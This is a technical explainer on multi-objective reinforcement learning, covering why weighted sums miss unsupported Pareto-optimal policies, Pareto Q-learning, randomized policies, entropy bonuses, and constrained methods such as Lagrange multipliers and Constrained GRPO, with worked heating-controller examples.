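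CH = { π : for some w, w · V(π) ≥ w · V(π′) for every policy π′ }

If all the weights are positive, every policy in this set is Pareto-optimal. The set may not include every Pareto-optimal policy, and those it leaves out are called unsupported.

A convex front bulges towards better values, and a concave front sags away from them. Almost all the policies on a concave front can be unsupported. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example where linear weights can't find every Pareto-optimal deterministic policy. They note that an apparently contrary result by Lu and colleagues covers only policies that may randomize.

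### Evenly spaced weights

This geometry was known before it was used in reinforcement learning. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, called it well known that weighted sums reach all parts of a front only when the front is convex, and gave a geometrical argument for why. They also explained why evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced trade-offs, even on convex fronts.

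This is because a weight selects the point where the front has a particular slope. In the earlier controller example, energy times discomfort always equals 80. Discomfort gets a weight between 0 and 1, and energy gets one minus that weight.

| Weight on discomfort | Energy (kWh) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| 0.3 | 5.9 | 13.7 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 13.7 | 5.9 |
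| 0.9 | 26.8 | 3.0 |

The first increase in weight adds 2.9 kWh and the last adds 13.1 kWh. To get policies at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 kWh, an engineer would need weights of about 0.24, 0.56, 0.74, 0.83 and 0.89, which nobody could guess without already knowing the shape of the front. Hayes and colleagues similarly note that doubling the reward for a power plant's output need not double the output.

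### Deep Sea Treasure

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) brought the argument to reinforcement learning in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. They wanted systems to produce a set of policies that approximates the whole front, and argued that scalarization is fundamentally limited for this purpose. They also published three benchmarks with known fronts, which let researchers count the policies a method misses.

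Vamplew's group designed Deep Sea Treasure, which became one of the most popular benchmarks in the field. The agent steers a submarine through a 10-by-11 grid, starting in the top left corner and moving one square per unit of time. The sea floor slopes down to the right and holds ten treasures, with more valuable ones further away. The agent has two objectives, to reach a valuable treasure and to keep the trip short, and the shortest route to each treasure is Pareto-optimal.

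The last two columns of the table apply a discount factor of 0.9, which the experiments described below also used.

| Treasure | Moves | Discounted treasure | Discounted moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.62 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.97 | 4.10 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.66 | 5.22 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.83 | 5.70 |
| 16 | 9 | 6.89 | 6.13 |
| 24 | 13 | 6.78 | 7.46 |
| 50 | 14 | 12.71 | 7.71 |
| 74 | 17 | 13.71 | 8.33 |
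| 124 | 19 | 18.61 | 8.65 |

Without discounting, the farthest treasure is worth 123 more than the nearest and takes 18 more moves, or 6.8 points per move. The treasure at 17 moves is worth 74, but it would have to be worth at least 110 to reach the straight line between the nearest and farthest treasures. The other seven treasures also fall below the line, so eight of the ten policies are unsupported. The same eight are unsupported with discounting.

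An engineer can predict what a sweep of weights will return. With discounting, the farthest treasure is worth 17.61 points more than the nearest, but its time penalty is 7.65 larger. The two tie when the weight on treasure is 7.65 / (17.61 + 7.65) = 0.303. In a sweep of the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, the first four should therefore lead to the nearest treasure and the other seven to the farthest. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé ran this sweep in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and found the same split, with seven weights giving one policy and four giving the other.

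### Pareto Q-learning

An algorithm can avoid the problem by not using weights at all. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with one number for each state and action, its estimate of the return from taking that action and behaving as well as possible afterwards. Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) introduced in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, keeps a set of vectors instead, one for each worthwhile way of continuing. After taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, the algorithm does the following:

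1. Collect the vectors for all actions in s′ and delete any that another vector dominates.
2. Store the remaining set with s and a.
3. Update the average immediate reward for a in s, which the algorithm stores separately.
4. Whenever it needs the full set for s and a, multiply each stored vector by γ and add the average immediate reward.

Because the set for s′ keeps changing during learning, an algorithm that stored only the totals would have to work out which old vector corresponds to which new one. Storing the two parts separately avoids this.

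In Deep Sea Treasure, moving down from the start reaches the nearest treasure at once, so the set for that action contains only (1, −1). Moving right gives an immediate reward of (0, −1) and leads to a square from which the farthest treasure is worth (20.68, −8.50). Multiplying that value by 0.9 and adding the immediate reward gives (18.61, −8.65), the last row of the table. Neither vector dominates the other, so the algorithm keeps both.

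A user then picks a vector, and the agent has to follow it consistently, because a series of arbitrary undominated actions can add up to a dominated trip. An agent aiming for (18.61, −8.65) moves right, subtracts the immediate reward, divides by 0.9, and looks in the next square for an action whose set contains (20.68, −8.50).

Pareto Q-learning can find unsupported policies as easily as supported ones because it does not rank policies by a weighted sum of their objectives. Van Moffaert and Nowé argue that it converges if the agent tries every action in every state often enough, though they give no formal proof.

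The table can take a lot of memory because it needs an entry for every combination of state and action, and each entry holds a set that can grow exponentially. For example, suppose a heater can either save 1 kWh or avoid 1 kelvin-hour of discomfort in each hour of the day. With a discount factor of 0.9, every sequence of choices gives a different total and none dominates another, so one day has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, undominated vectors.

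### Two policies out of ten

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares Pareto Q-learning with two weighted versions of Q-learning. One uses a weighted sum, and the other uses the Chebyshev formula, which takes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Each weighted version trained eleven agents, one for each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table gives averages over ten random seeds. "Distance" measures how far the policies on the true front are from those the method found, and hypervolume is a common overall score.

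| | Policies found | Distance | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 4.12 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 3.61 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 0.14 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 0 | 801.84 |

The linear agents found only the nearest and farthest treasures. Pareto Q-learning converged after about 60,000 steps, compared with about 150,000 for the weighted methods.

Pareto Q-learning found all nine policies that are Pareto-optimal in the discounted problem the agents faced. Shah and Jeewa report that it missed one policy, the route to the treasure worth 24, but the table of treasures shows that this shouldn't count as a miss. After discounting, the treasure worth 16 is both more valuable and quicker to reach, so it dominates the one worth 24.

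Agents trained with weights also found other policies during training and then lost them. Shah and Jeewa suspect a bias towards certain regions of the front. For linear weights, the front's geometry is enough to explain the loss, because an agent that has found only an intermediate treasure will abandon it once it learns that one of the extremes scores higher. Successful training on a weighted sum therefore discards the unsupported policies.

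The linear result is solid, since Van Moffaert and colleagues also found two policies out of ten. The Chebyshev result is less certain, because Van Moffaert and colleagues found eight policies and Shah and Jeewa found three. Different counting methods may explain part of this gap. Van Moffaert and colleagues credited a single weight setting with as many as six policies, while Shah and Jeewa recorded one policy per setting at each evaluation.

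### How hypervolume conceals the gap

By hypervolume alone, the linear agents did well, scoring 97% of the maximum. Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, measured from a reference point worse than all of them. Suppose the heating controller's reference point is 25 kWh and 50 kelvin-hours. Each policy covers the rectangle between itself and that point. Low and High together cover an area of 420, counting the overlap once, and adding Medium raises it to 570, so the score without Medium is 74% of the maximum.

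If the reference point is instead 100 kWh and 100 kelvin-hours, Medium still adds exactly 150, but the total area is 8,920 without it and 9,070 with it, so leaving it out reduces the total area by less than 2%. The same omission can therefore look serious or trivial depending on the reference point. Changing the units would not affect these percentages, because it multiplies every area by the same factor.

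Van Moffaert and Nowé recommend basing the reference point on the worst possible value of each objective. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of moves can never exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Shah and Jeewa set the reference for moves to 50, a value they took from an online discussion about the software. With a reference of 50, the route to the farthest treasure covers 96% of the maximum area by itself, so the other policies can add almost nothing. With a reference of 10, the two linear policies would cover only about 57%.

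Van Moffaert and colleagues measured hypervolume on undiscounted returns, from a reference point of 25 moves and no treasure. Their two linear policies scored 762, 66% of the 1,155 that the full front would score. A hypervolume is therefore hard to interpret without the reference point and the number of distinct policies.

### When linear weights do better

Shah and Jeewa's second task, Four-Room, had a different outcome. The agent moves through four connected rooms, collecting red circles, green triangles and blue squares on its way to a goal. With three objectives, the sweep needed 64 weight settings. Linear weights reached a hypervolume of 71.4, compared with 49 for Chebyshev, and found more policies (12 compared with 9 in the results table, but 14 compared with 11 in the text). The linear policies concentrated on red circles. The Chebyshev policies were more spread out but rarely collected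 many shapes of all three kinds.

Linear weights can therefore be the better choice where enough of the front is convex. The comparison can't show how many policies either method missed, because nobody knows the true front for Four-Room. Pareto Q-learning might have found that front, but the task has too many state-action pairs for its table.

### Recognizing the problem in practice

In most real tasks, as in Four-Room, the true front is unknown. The practical sign of unsupported policies is that many weight settings return the same few policies. In Deep Sea Treasure, 11 settings produced two policies, and in Four-Room, 64 settings produced at most 14.

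This sign is suggestive, but it can have other causes. The weights may be too far apart to find a policy that scores highest only in a narrow range, like the 9 kWh version of Medium. Training may also have failed. Van Moffaert and colleagues tested agents using linear scalarization on a task where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. With most weight settings, the agents never got out within the time limit.

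Training several more agents at the weight where two neighbouring policies tie helps to distinguish between these explanations. If a supported policy lies between the two, it will score higher than both at that weight, and a well-trained agent should find it. If training keeps producing the same two policies, any others in between are probably unsupported, or there may be none, and trying more weights can't show which.

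Saved copies of half-trained agents can include unsupported policies, the optimal trade-offs that no weighting selects. An engineer can evaluate each copy on every objective and keep those that no other policy dominates. In Deep Sea Treasure, this would have preserved some of the routes that the linear agents found and then abandoned. The method takes little extra effort, but it depends on luck because training doesn't steer agents towards unsupported policies.

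## Whether randomized policies remove the problem

Medium is no longer Pareto-optimal if the controller can choose randomly between policies each day. Suppose it picks Low with probability 5/9 and High with probability 4/9. Over many days it averages (5 × 2 + 4 × 20) / 9 = 10 kWh, the same as Medium, and (5 × 40 + 4 × 2) / 9 = 23.1 kelvin-hours of discomfort, compared with Medium's 25. The mixture dominates Medium on average, so a weighted sum that never selects Medium does not exclude a Pareto-optimal policy by doing so.

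Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this holds in general. They prove that the set of achievable averages is convex when policies may randomize, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so every Pareto-optimal value is optimal for some set of weights. By their account, researchers had believed for more than a decade that this set has an irregular shape, which would keep weighted sums from reaching the whole front.

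The theorem covers stationary policies, which draw a new action at every step with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The controller that picks Low or High each morning can reach any point between Low and High, but it is not stationary because it has to remember its choice all day. The theorem shows that an agent without that memory can reach the same averages.

### Why the averages form a convex set

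The shorter of the two proofs that Lu and colleagues give relies on counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. Let x(s, a) be the discounted share of time it spends taking action a in state s:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

These shares add up to 1, and they determine the value on every objective:

V = Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Now take two policies with shares x₁ and x₂, and look for a policy whose value lies halfway between theirs.

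1. Average the two sets of shares.
2. Check that an agent could produce the result. Shares are possible if none is negative and if the time spent in each state matches the time the agent starts there or arrives from elsewhere. In symbols, with μ(s′) the probability of starting in s′, Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ x(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a). These equations are linear, so the average satisfies them if x₁ and x₂ do.
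3. Build the policy. In each state, take action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total share of that state.

The value is a linear function of the shares, so it lies exactly halfway too. The same is true of any other point on the line.

The new policy weights each old policy's action probabilities by how often that policy reaches the state, so the result usually isn't a simple average. Suppose two heating policies differ only in what they do when the house is very cold. The first turns the heater on, and the house is very cold 10% of the time. The second leaves it off, and the house is very cold 30% of the time. When the house is very cold, the halfway policy should turn the heater on with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%. A probability of 50% would follow the first policy too often.

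Lu and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) extends the result to undiscounted long-run averages, provided that under any given stationary policy the agent ends up in the same recurring group of states wherever it starts.

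### Corners and edges

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that the set of averages is also a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners, and that deterministic policies achieve all the corners. They assume that the agent has some chance of starting in each state. The deterministic policies at two neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action for just one state, and an agent can then reach any point on the edge between the corners by randomizing in that state alone.

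Lu and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, A and B. Whichever action the agent takes, it is equally likely to stay in its current state or move to the other one. In the first state, A gives a reward of (1, 5) and B gives (5, 1). In the second, A gives (10, 1) and B gives (5, 2). With a discount factor of 0.5, the value from the first state is 1.5 times the reward chosen there plus 0.5 times the reward chosen in the second state.

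| Action in first state | Action in second state | Value | Weight on objective 1 that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | (4, 8.5) | Below 0.167 |
| A | A | (6.5, 8) | 0.167 to 0.5 |
| B | A | (12.5, 2) | Above 0.5 |
| B | B | (10, 2.5) | None |

The last policy is unsupported, like Medium. But an agent that takes A with probability 5/12 in the first state and always takes A in the second gets (10, 4.5). The true front is the two straight edges joining the first three policies in the table.

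The theorem applies to a fixed starting point. An agent that tosses a fair coin in both states gets (8.25, 5.25) from the first state, but another policy gets (8.25, 6.25) from there. Yet Lu and colleagues show that no policy does better from both starting states at once. A designer who compares policies across all starting states can therefore still find undominated policies that no weights select, although this gap closes as γ approaches 1.

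### Weights still return corners

Lu and colleagues accept that weighted sums perform poorly in practice, and their geometry explains why. In the table, every point between two corners requires a weight of exactly 1/6 or 1/2. Any other weight returns a corner. At those weights, all policies on the corresponding edge tie, so an algorithm may return any of them. Most algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which excludes nearly the whole front.

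The heating controller has the same difficulty. At the exchange rate where Low and High tie, every mixture of the two ties with them, so even an engineer who knew this rate exactly couldn't use it to select the mixture that uses High on four days in nine.

With three or more objectives, knowing the corners of the front isn't enough to determine its shape. Li, Ju and Shroff describe fronts that include an edge but none of the faces next to it, and sampling weights will almost never find such an edge. Their algorithm solves one weighted problem to find a first corner, then moves along the edges by changing the action in one state at a time. With 8 states and 7 actions, each corner has 48 candidate neighbours, out of 5.8 million deterministic policies. In tests up to that size, the algorithm recovered every face, but it needs a complete model of the environment.

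Someone with linear preferences loses nothing if linear scalarization returns only corners. If they want a point in the middle of an edge, that suggests their preferences are nonlinear.

### Adding a bonus for randomness

Lu and colleagues bend the flat edges outwards so that weights can select points between corners. Their algorithm, concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL), adds α · f(π) to every objective at every step, where f is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities π. For f they use entropy, which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. On the curved front, each set of weights has a single best point, which moves smoothly as the weights change.

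In the two-state example the effect is easy to calculate. With weight w on objective 1, A scores 5 − 4w in the first state and B scores 1 + 4w. The best policy under the entropy bonus then takes A there with probability

1 / (1 + e^((8w − 4)/α))

Without the bonus, this probability jumps from 1 to 0 at w = 0.5. The next table shows how the bonus smooths the jump and what the agent earns at equal weights, excluding the bonus. On the true edge, the two values add up to 14.5.

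| α | Weights at which A has probability 90% and 10% | Value at equal weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.473 and 0.527 | (9.50, 5.00) | 14.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.363 and 0.637 | (9.46, 5.01) | 14.46 |
| 2 | Never reaches either | (8.83, 5.13) | 13.96 |

With α at 0.5, a weight of 0.52 gives about (9.9, 4.5), close to the mixture that dominated the unsupported policy. With α at 0.1, the engineer must choose the weight much more precisely. With α at 2, the agent also randomizes in the second state, where A is clearly better, and it can no longer reach the ends of the front. Lu and colleagues saw the same trade-off with a simulated hopping robot. Raising α made training faster and more consistent, but at 0.8, the highest value they tried, final performance fell.

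The bonus also brings back the problem of units, because the effect of α depends on the scale of the weighted rewards. If someone multiplies all the rewards by ten, α has to grow tenfold to have the same effect. Lu and colleagues used values of α from 0.005 for a simulated humanoid to 0.2 for the hopping robot.

On four simulated robots, with five seeds each, CAPQL scored higher than earlier methods and varied less between seeds. These results are good evidence that the bonus stabilizes learning. They provide little evidence about whether CAPQL finds the points between corners, because the score was the weighted return at randomly drawn weights, and for any weights, some corner scores at least as high as every point between corners. The robots also have continuous states and actions, which the convexity theorem doesn't cover. Lu and colleagues did check coverage in the two-state example,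 where CAPQL learned the whole bent front.

Ties also disappear, without any bonus for randomness, if a curved formula combines the average values. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff function. For any set of positive weights, any two of the best policies have the same value on each objective. The proof covers agents that must keep average costs below safety limits, and it needs the full set of randomized policies.

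### When a network cannot mix

The convexity proof assumes that the agent can set its action probabilities separately in every state. A neural network policy may not allow this, because it shares parameters across states.

Suppose a room gets warm only if the heater runs for two hours in a row, using 5 kWh an hour. An agent that observes whether the heater ran in the first hour can toss a fair coin once and then repeat its choice. It uses 5 kWh on average over the two hours, and the room gets warm half the time. An agent that ignores what happened in the first hour has to toss a new coin in the second. It also uses 5 kWh on average, but the room gets warm only a quarter of the time.

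More generally, if this network heats with probability p each hour, it uses 10p kWh and warms the room with probability p². Plotted against energy use, the probability of warming the room lies below the straight line between never heating and always heating. Maximizing a weighted sum therefore selects only p = 0 or p = 1, and all values in between are unsupported even though the network randomizes.

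Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks that take the weights as an input. They note that such a network can represent an entire convex front if it is expressive enough, but leave the other case open. One design that blended the action probabilities of separate outputs for each objective wasn't expressive enough in their early experiments. Randomness was also hard to maintain. In a simulated mining task, all 12 configurations with an entropy bonus of 0.001 collapsed, while 0.01 worked well. They partly credit their good results to randomized policies, which covered the front more densely than the deterministic policies of competing methods.

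An engineer can get around a single network's limits by training several networks and picking one at random at the start of each episode. The expected return on each objective is then the average of the networks' expected returns, weighted by the probability of picking each network, whatever policies the networks can represent. Hayes and colleagues point out that mixing the deterministic policies selected by weighted sums is enough to build the entire front.

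### Average comfort and cold days

The house that runs Low on five days in nine is more comfortable on average than the house that runs Medium, but it is cold on most days. This variation between days matters only if we judge policies by their average utility (ESR) rather than by the utility of their average outcome (SER).

Suppose long cold spells are disproportionately unpleasant, so the cost of a day is

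energy + 0.012 × discomfort²

(The 0.012 has units too, kWh per squared kelvin-hour.) For simplicity, let each policy produce the same figures every day.

| Policy | Average of the daily costs | Cost of the average day |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Medium | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| High | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Low on 5 days in 9, High on 4 | 20.7 | 16.4 |

If we average first, the mixture has the lowest cost, because 23.1 kelvin-hours is a moderate figure. But each day in that house has either 40 or 2 kelvin-hours of discomfort, and squaring makes the cost of the cold days very high. If we calculate each day's cost before averaging, Medium has the lowest cost. Changing the mixture's proportions doesn't change this result, since its average daily cost always lies between Low's and High's.

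The convexity theorem is about averages, so it can't show that randomizing is harmless to people who experience one day at a time. Medium still has the highest average utility, even though the mixture dominates it on both averages.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which an agent chooses among three actions and utility is the sum of the logarithms of two returns. Total returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) reproduce the paper's scores. An even mixture of the first and third actions has average returns of (5, 5), so the utility of the average is log 25, compared with log 16 for the balanced second action. If utility is calculated for each outcome and then averaged, the mixture scores log 9 and the balanced action is best. A linear sum never selects the balanced action.

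Randomizing doesn't make up for a lack of memory either. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) includes a task in which an agent that tracks its past rewards gets a utility of 4 in every episode. The paper shows that an agent that sees only the current state averages at most 2, even if it randomizes.

### When randomizing is acceptable

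In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) link the choice between SER and ESR to whether outcomes have time to average out. A company that processes many videos every day cares about average power use and average delay, so a mixture of policies suits it. A patient who is treated once has no average to rely on. Hayes and colleagues add that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. They also rule out any policy that might open a dam's gates and drain the reservoir onto a town, however good its other outcomes are.

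Average energy use can be the right measure of a mixed policy when energy can be stored. The off-grid house gets 12 kWh of solar energy a day. Without a battery, it can never run High, so any mixture that includes High is impossible too. With a large enough battery, the house can save 10 kWh on each Low day and draw 8 extra on each High day. Running High on five days in nine then uses exactly 12 kWh a day on average and leaves an average of 18.9 kelvin-hours of discomfort, compared with Medium's 25. The residents still have to tolerate the cold Low days, because the battery evens out the energy supply but not the discomfort.

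Some problems involve several timescales. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances. In their model, harm rises most steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task, the expected daily dose is a tolerable 17.5, but it adds up to 525 over 30 days. Sharing the task lowers that total, but the other two workers would get 28 or 56 on each day they did it. An average over workers and months would hide both the high monthly total and the high daily doses.

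When averages matter, randomization is often unnecessary. A controller that runs Low and High in a fixed nine-day rotation gets the same averages as the random one, but it also lets residents know which days will be cold and guarantees that those days are spread evenly. A landlord who permanently assigned Low to five houses and High to four would get the same average across the nine houses, but five households would be cold all winter.

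An engineer considering a mixture should therefore look at each policy separately. If the residents would never accept a day with 40 kelvin-hours of discomfort, the engineer has to remove Low before mixing. That leaves Medium and High, and a weighted sum selects Medium at any exchange rate below 0.435 kWh per kelvin-hour.

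## Replacing weights with limits, priorities or nonlinear formulas

Ruling out Low because residents won't accept a day with 40 kelvin-hours of discomfort sets a limit on discomfort. The residents can decide how many kelvin-hours are too many without having to decide what each one is worth. A designer can also rank the objectives by priority or combine them with a nonlinear formula. Each approach still requires a judgement about the objectives, but not a fixed exchange rate between them.

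### Limits and the prices they imply

A constrained problem has one objective to optimize and a limit on each of the others:

minimize E(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d

Here E(π) and D(π) are the average energy use and discomfort under policy π, and d is the limit. Suppose d is 20 kelvin-hours and the controller may choose at random each day. The lowest-energy solution is then to run High on 52.6% of days and Low on the rest, which uses 11.5 kWh a day. If the controller can't randomize, only High meets the limit, and it uses 20 kWh a day.

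The usual way to solve such problems is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = E(π) + λ(D(π) − d)

For any fixed λ this is an ordinary weighted sum, with λ in kWh per kelvin-hour. The algorithm looks for the policy with the lowest L, then raises λ if discomfort is above the limit and lowers it otherwise:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(D − d))

where η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price for violating the constraint. It warns that the policy breaks the limit if the price reacts too slowly and becomes too cautious if it reacts too strongly.

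For the heating controller, the right penalty is 18/38 = 0.474 kWh per kelvin-hour, which is also the extra energy needed to tighten the limit by one kelvin-hour. The designer can use this figure to check the limit. If the resident would use only 0.3 kWh to avoid a kelvin-hour, a limit of 20 kelvin-hours is stricter than the resident wants.

But at an exchange rate of 0.474, Low, High and every mixture of them tie, and some of these, such as Low alone, break the limit. The correct weight therefore isn't enough to identify the solution.

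Limits have units, but they are easy to convert. In Fahrenheit, the limit becomes 36, the multiplier λ falls to 0.263, and the best behavior stays the same. The step size also needs converting, or λ would change 3.24 times as fast relative to its size.

### Multipliers that keep moving

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, gives an example that no fixed weighting solves. A robot patrols two regions joined by a middle area. From the middle it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the middle. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the middle. The robot can solve the problem by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options, because it then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

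Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step in the middle and a fixed number of points per step in each region. If one region gives more points than the other, the best policy never visits the region that gives fewer. If both give the same number and it is less than 1, the best policies spend half their time in the middle, which is too much. If both give the same number and it is more than 1, the best policy is to stay in one region forever. If both give exactly 1, every policy earns one point per step. The convexity theorem still holds, because the right policy is optimal for these weights, but every other policy is optimal for them too.

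Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to update the multipliers after training. They train a policy that takes the multipliers as an input, so it can choose actions for any multiplier values. In operation, the multipliers start at zero and change after every period according to how the robot has performed so far.

The same method works for the heating controller. Suppose η is 0.001 and λ starts at 0.46. Low is the best policy at that value, and its discomfort is 20 above the limit, so λ rises to 0.48. The next day High is best, and its discomfort is 18 below the limit, so λ falls to 0.462. After 19 days, the controller has run Low nine times and High ten times, and λ is back at 0.46. The averages are 20 kelvin-hours and 11.5 kWh, as required, although no single value of λ would have produced them.

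Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every limit with probability one. The objective falls short of the best possible value by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible difference between a single reward and its limit. For the heating controller, this bound is 0.001 × 20² / 2 = 0.2 kWh a day. The proof assumes that some policy keeps every average strictly within its limit. If no policy can meet all the limits, the multipliers keep growing and the agent eventually ignores its main objective.

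Most engineers stop updating the multipliers after training and deploy the final policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees don't cover that policy. Those guarantees apply to a policy drawn at random from all those that training produced, and any one of these may badly violate the limits. A heating controller trained this way would end up with Low or High, depending on when training stopped.

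Their remedy adds a squared penalty, which in the heating example is (β/2)(D − d)² near the limit. At λ = 0.474, the rest of L is the same for every mixture of Low and High, so the squared term makes the mixture with exactly 20 kelvin-hours optimal. A single policy that randomizes can then satisfy the limit. The designer has to choose β, and a value that is too large makes training difficult. Under the guarantee, halving the error can take 64 times as many gradient calculations.

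### Limits on every episode

A limit on the average allows any number of very bad days if mild days offset them. A limit of 25 kelvin-hours on each day rules out Low, leaving Medium as the cheapest policy. A daily limit can therefore select a policy that no weighting selects.

To respect such a limit, the agent must know how much of the allowance it has used. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalizes every episode that exceeds the limit. With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy never exceeds the limit, if such a policy exists. If a broken window on a freezing night can push discomfort above 25 whatever the controller does, every policy scores minus infinity and the agent cannot rank them. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also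 tracks the accumulated cost but uses a bounded penalty, which suits limits on long-run averages.

### Constrained GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) combines multipliers with GRPO, which scores each attempt at a task against a group of other attempts. The designer writes each constraint as a yes-or-no check and sets the highest acceptable failure rate, such as 1%. A rate has no unit to convert, but every failure counts the same, so a slow bump counts as much as a fatal crash. The multipliers and the weight on the main reward always sum to 1.

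They compared adding the weighted rewards before normalizing, as GRPO usually does, with normalizing each reward separately first, as GDPO does.

The first test used fixed penalties in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, which covered a fifth of the squares, and keeping its battery charged. Girgis and colleagues tried nine weights on lava from 0 to 1, with a battery weight of either 0 or 0.1. When they added the rewards before normalizing, even a lava weight of 0.01 made the agent avoid lava almost completely. When they normalized each reward separately, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often. The small weight probably had such a large effect because normalizing the total cancels lava's weight when the attempts in a group differ only in lava, as it does with the penalties in ProSR.

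They then replaced the fixed penalties with limits of 1% on both lava and low battery. Adding the terms before normalizing them pushed both rates close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalization, the rates rose towards the limits, so the agent used the risk it was allowed, and results varied less across the five seeds.

In the second test, a driving benchmark, a vision-language model planned the car's path. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each 99% of the time. The comparison models used either four equal weights or weights tuned to the starting model's behavior, which put 0.8 on staying in the drivable area. The table shows results on real scenes, except for the last column, which gives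 the overall score on synthetic scenes. All the weighted sums in the table use separate normalization.

| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Score | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal weights | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Tuned weights | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
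| Constrained GRPO, added first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalized first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Both sets of fixed weights made the model worse overall than before training, because it drove further but left the road more often. Using limits instead made it better overall than before training. PPO-Lagrangian, an older method that uses multipliers with a different training algorithm, had the best score on the synthetic scenes and the fewest collisions, but made the least progress.

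The result is good evidence that limits are easier to set than weights, but Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights, so others might have worked. Neither constrained method met all three 99% limits on the test scenes. Enforcing a limit during training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will hold in new situations, and an engineer still has to check.

The third test used school mathematics problems, and the main reward was for short answers. The constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

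| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Average length at 7B (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, added first | 64.0 | 75.1 | 73.1 | 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalized first | 71.2 | 80.2 | 88.7 | 257 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4 | 64.2 | 89.1 | 328 |

At the largest size, GDPO's answers were half as long as those of Constrained GRPO with separate normalization, but far fewer were correct. PPO-Lagrangian was well behind Constrained GRPO at the two smaller sizes and very slightly ahead at the largest, with longer answers. Constrained GRPO's remaining advantage at that size is that it doesn't train a second network to predict returns.

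### Strict priorities and thresholds

A lexicographic rule ranks objectives the way a dictionary ranks words, with the second letter mattering only if the first letters match. If comfort comes first, policy A beats policy B when

D(A) < D(B), or D(A) = D(B) and E(A) < E(B)

The designer specifies only the order of the objectives, and changing their units has no effect. But exact ties are rare, so the second objective hardly ever matters. The heating controller would choose High even if that setting used 200 kWh.

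A threshold makes the rule more useful. The controller could choose the policy with the lowest energy use among those with at most 25 kelvin-hours of discomfort, or the policy with the least discomfort if none meets that threshold. This selects Medium. The rule works like a limit with a fallback, but the designer must now choose and convert the threshold.

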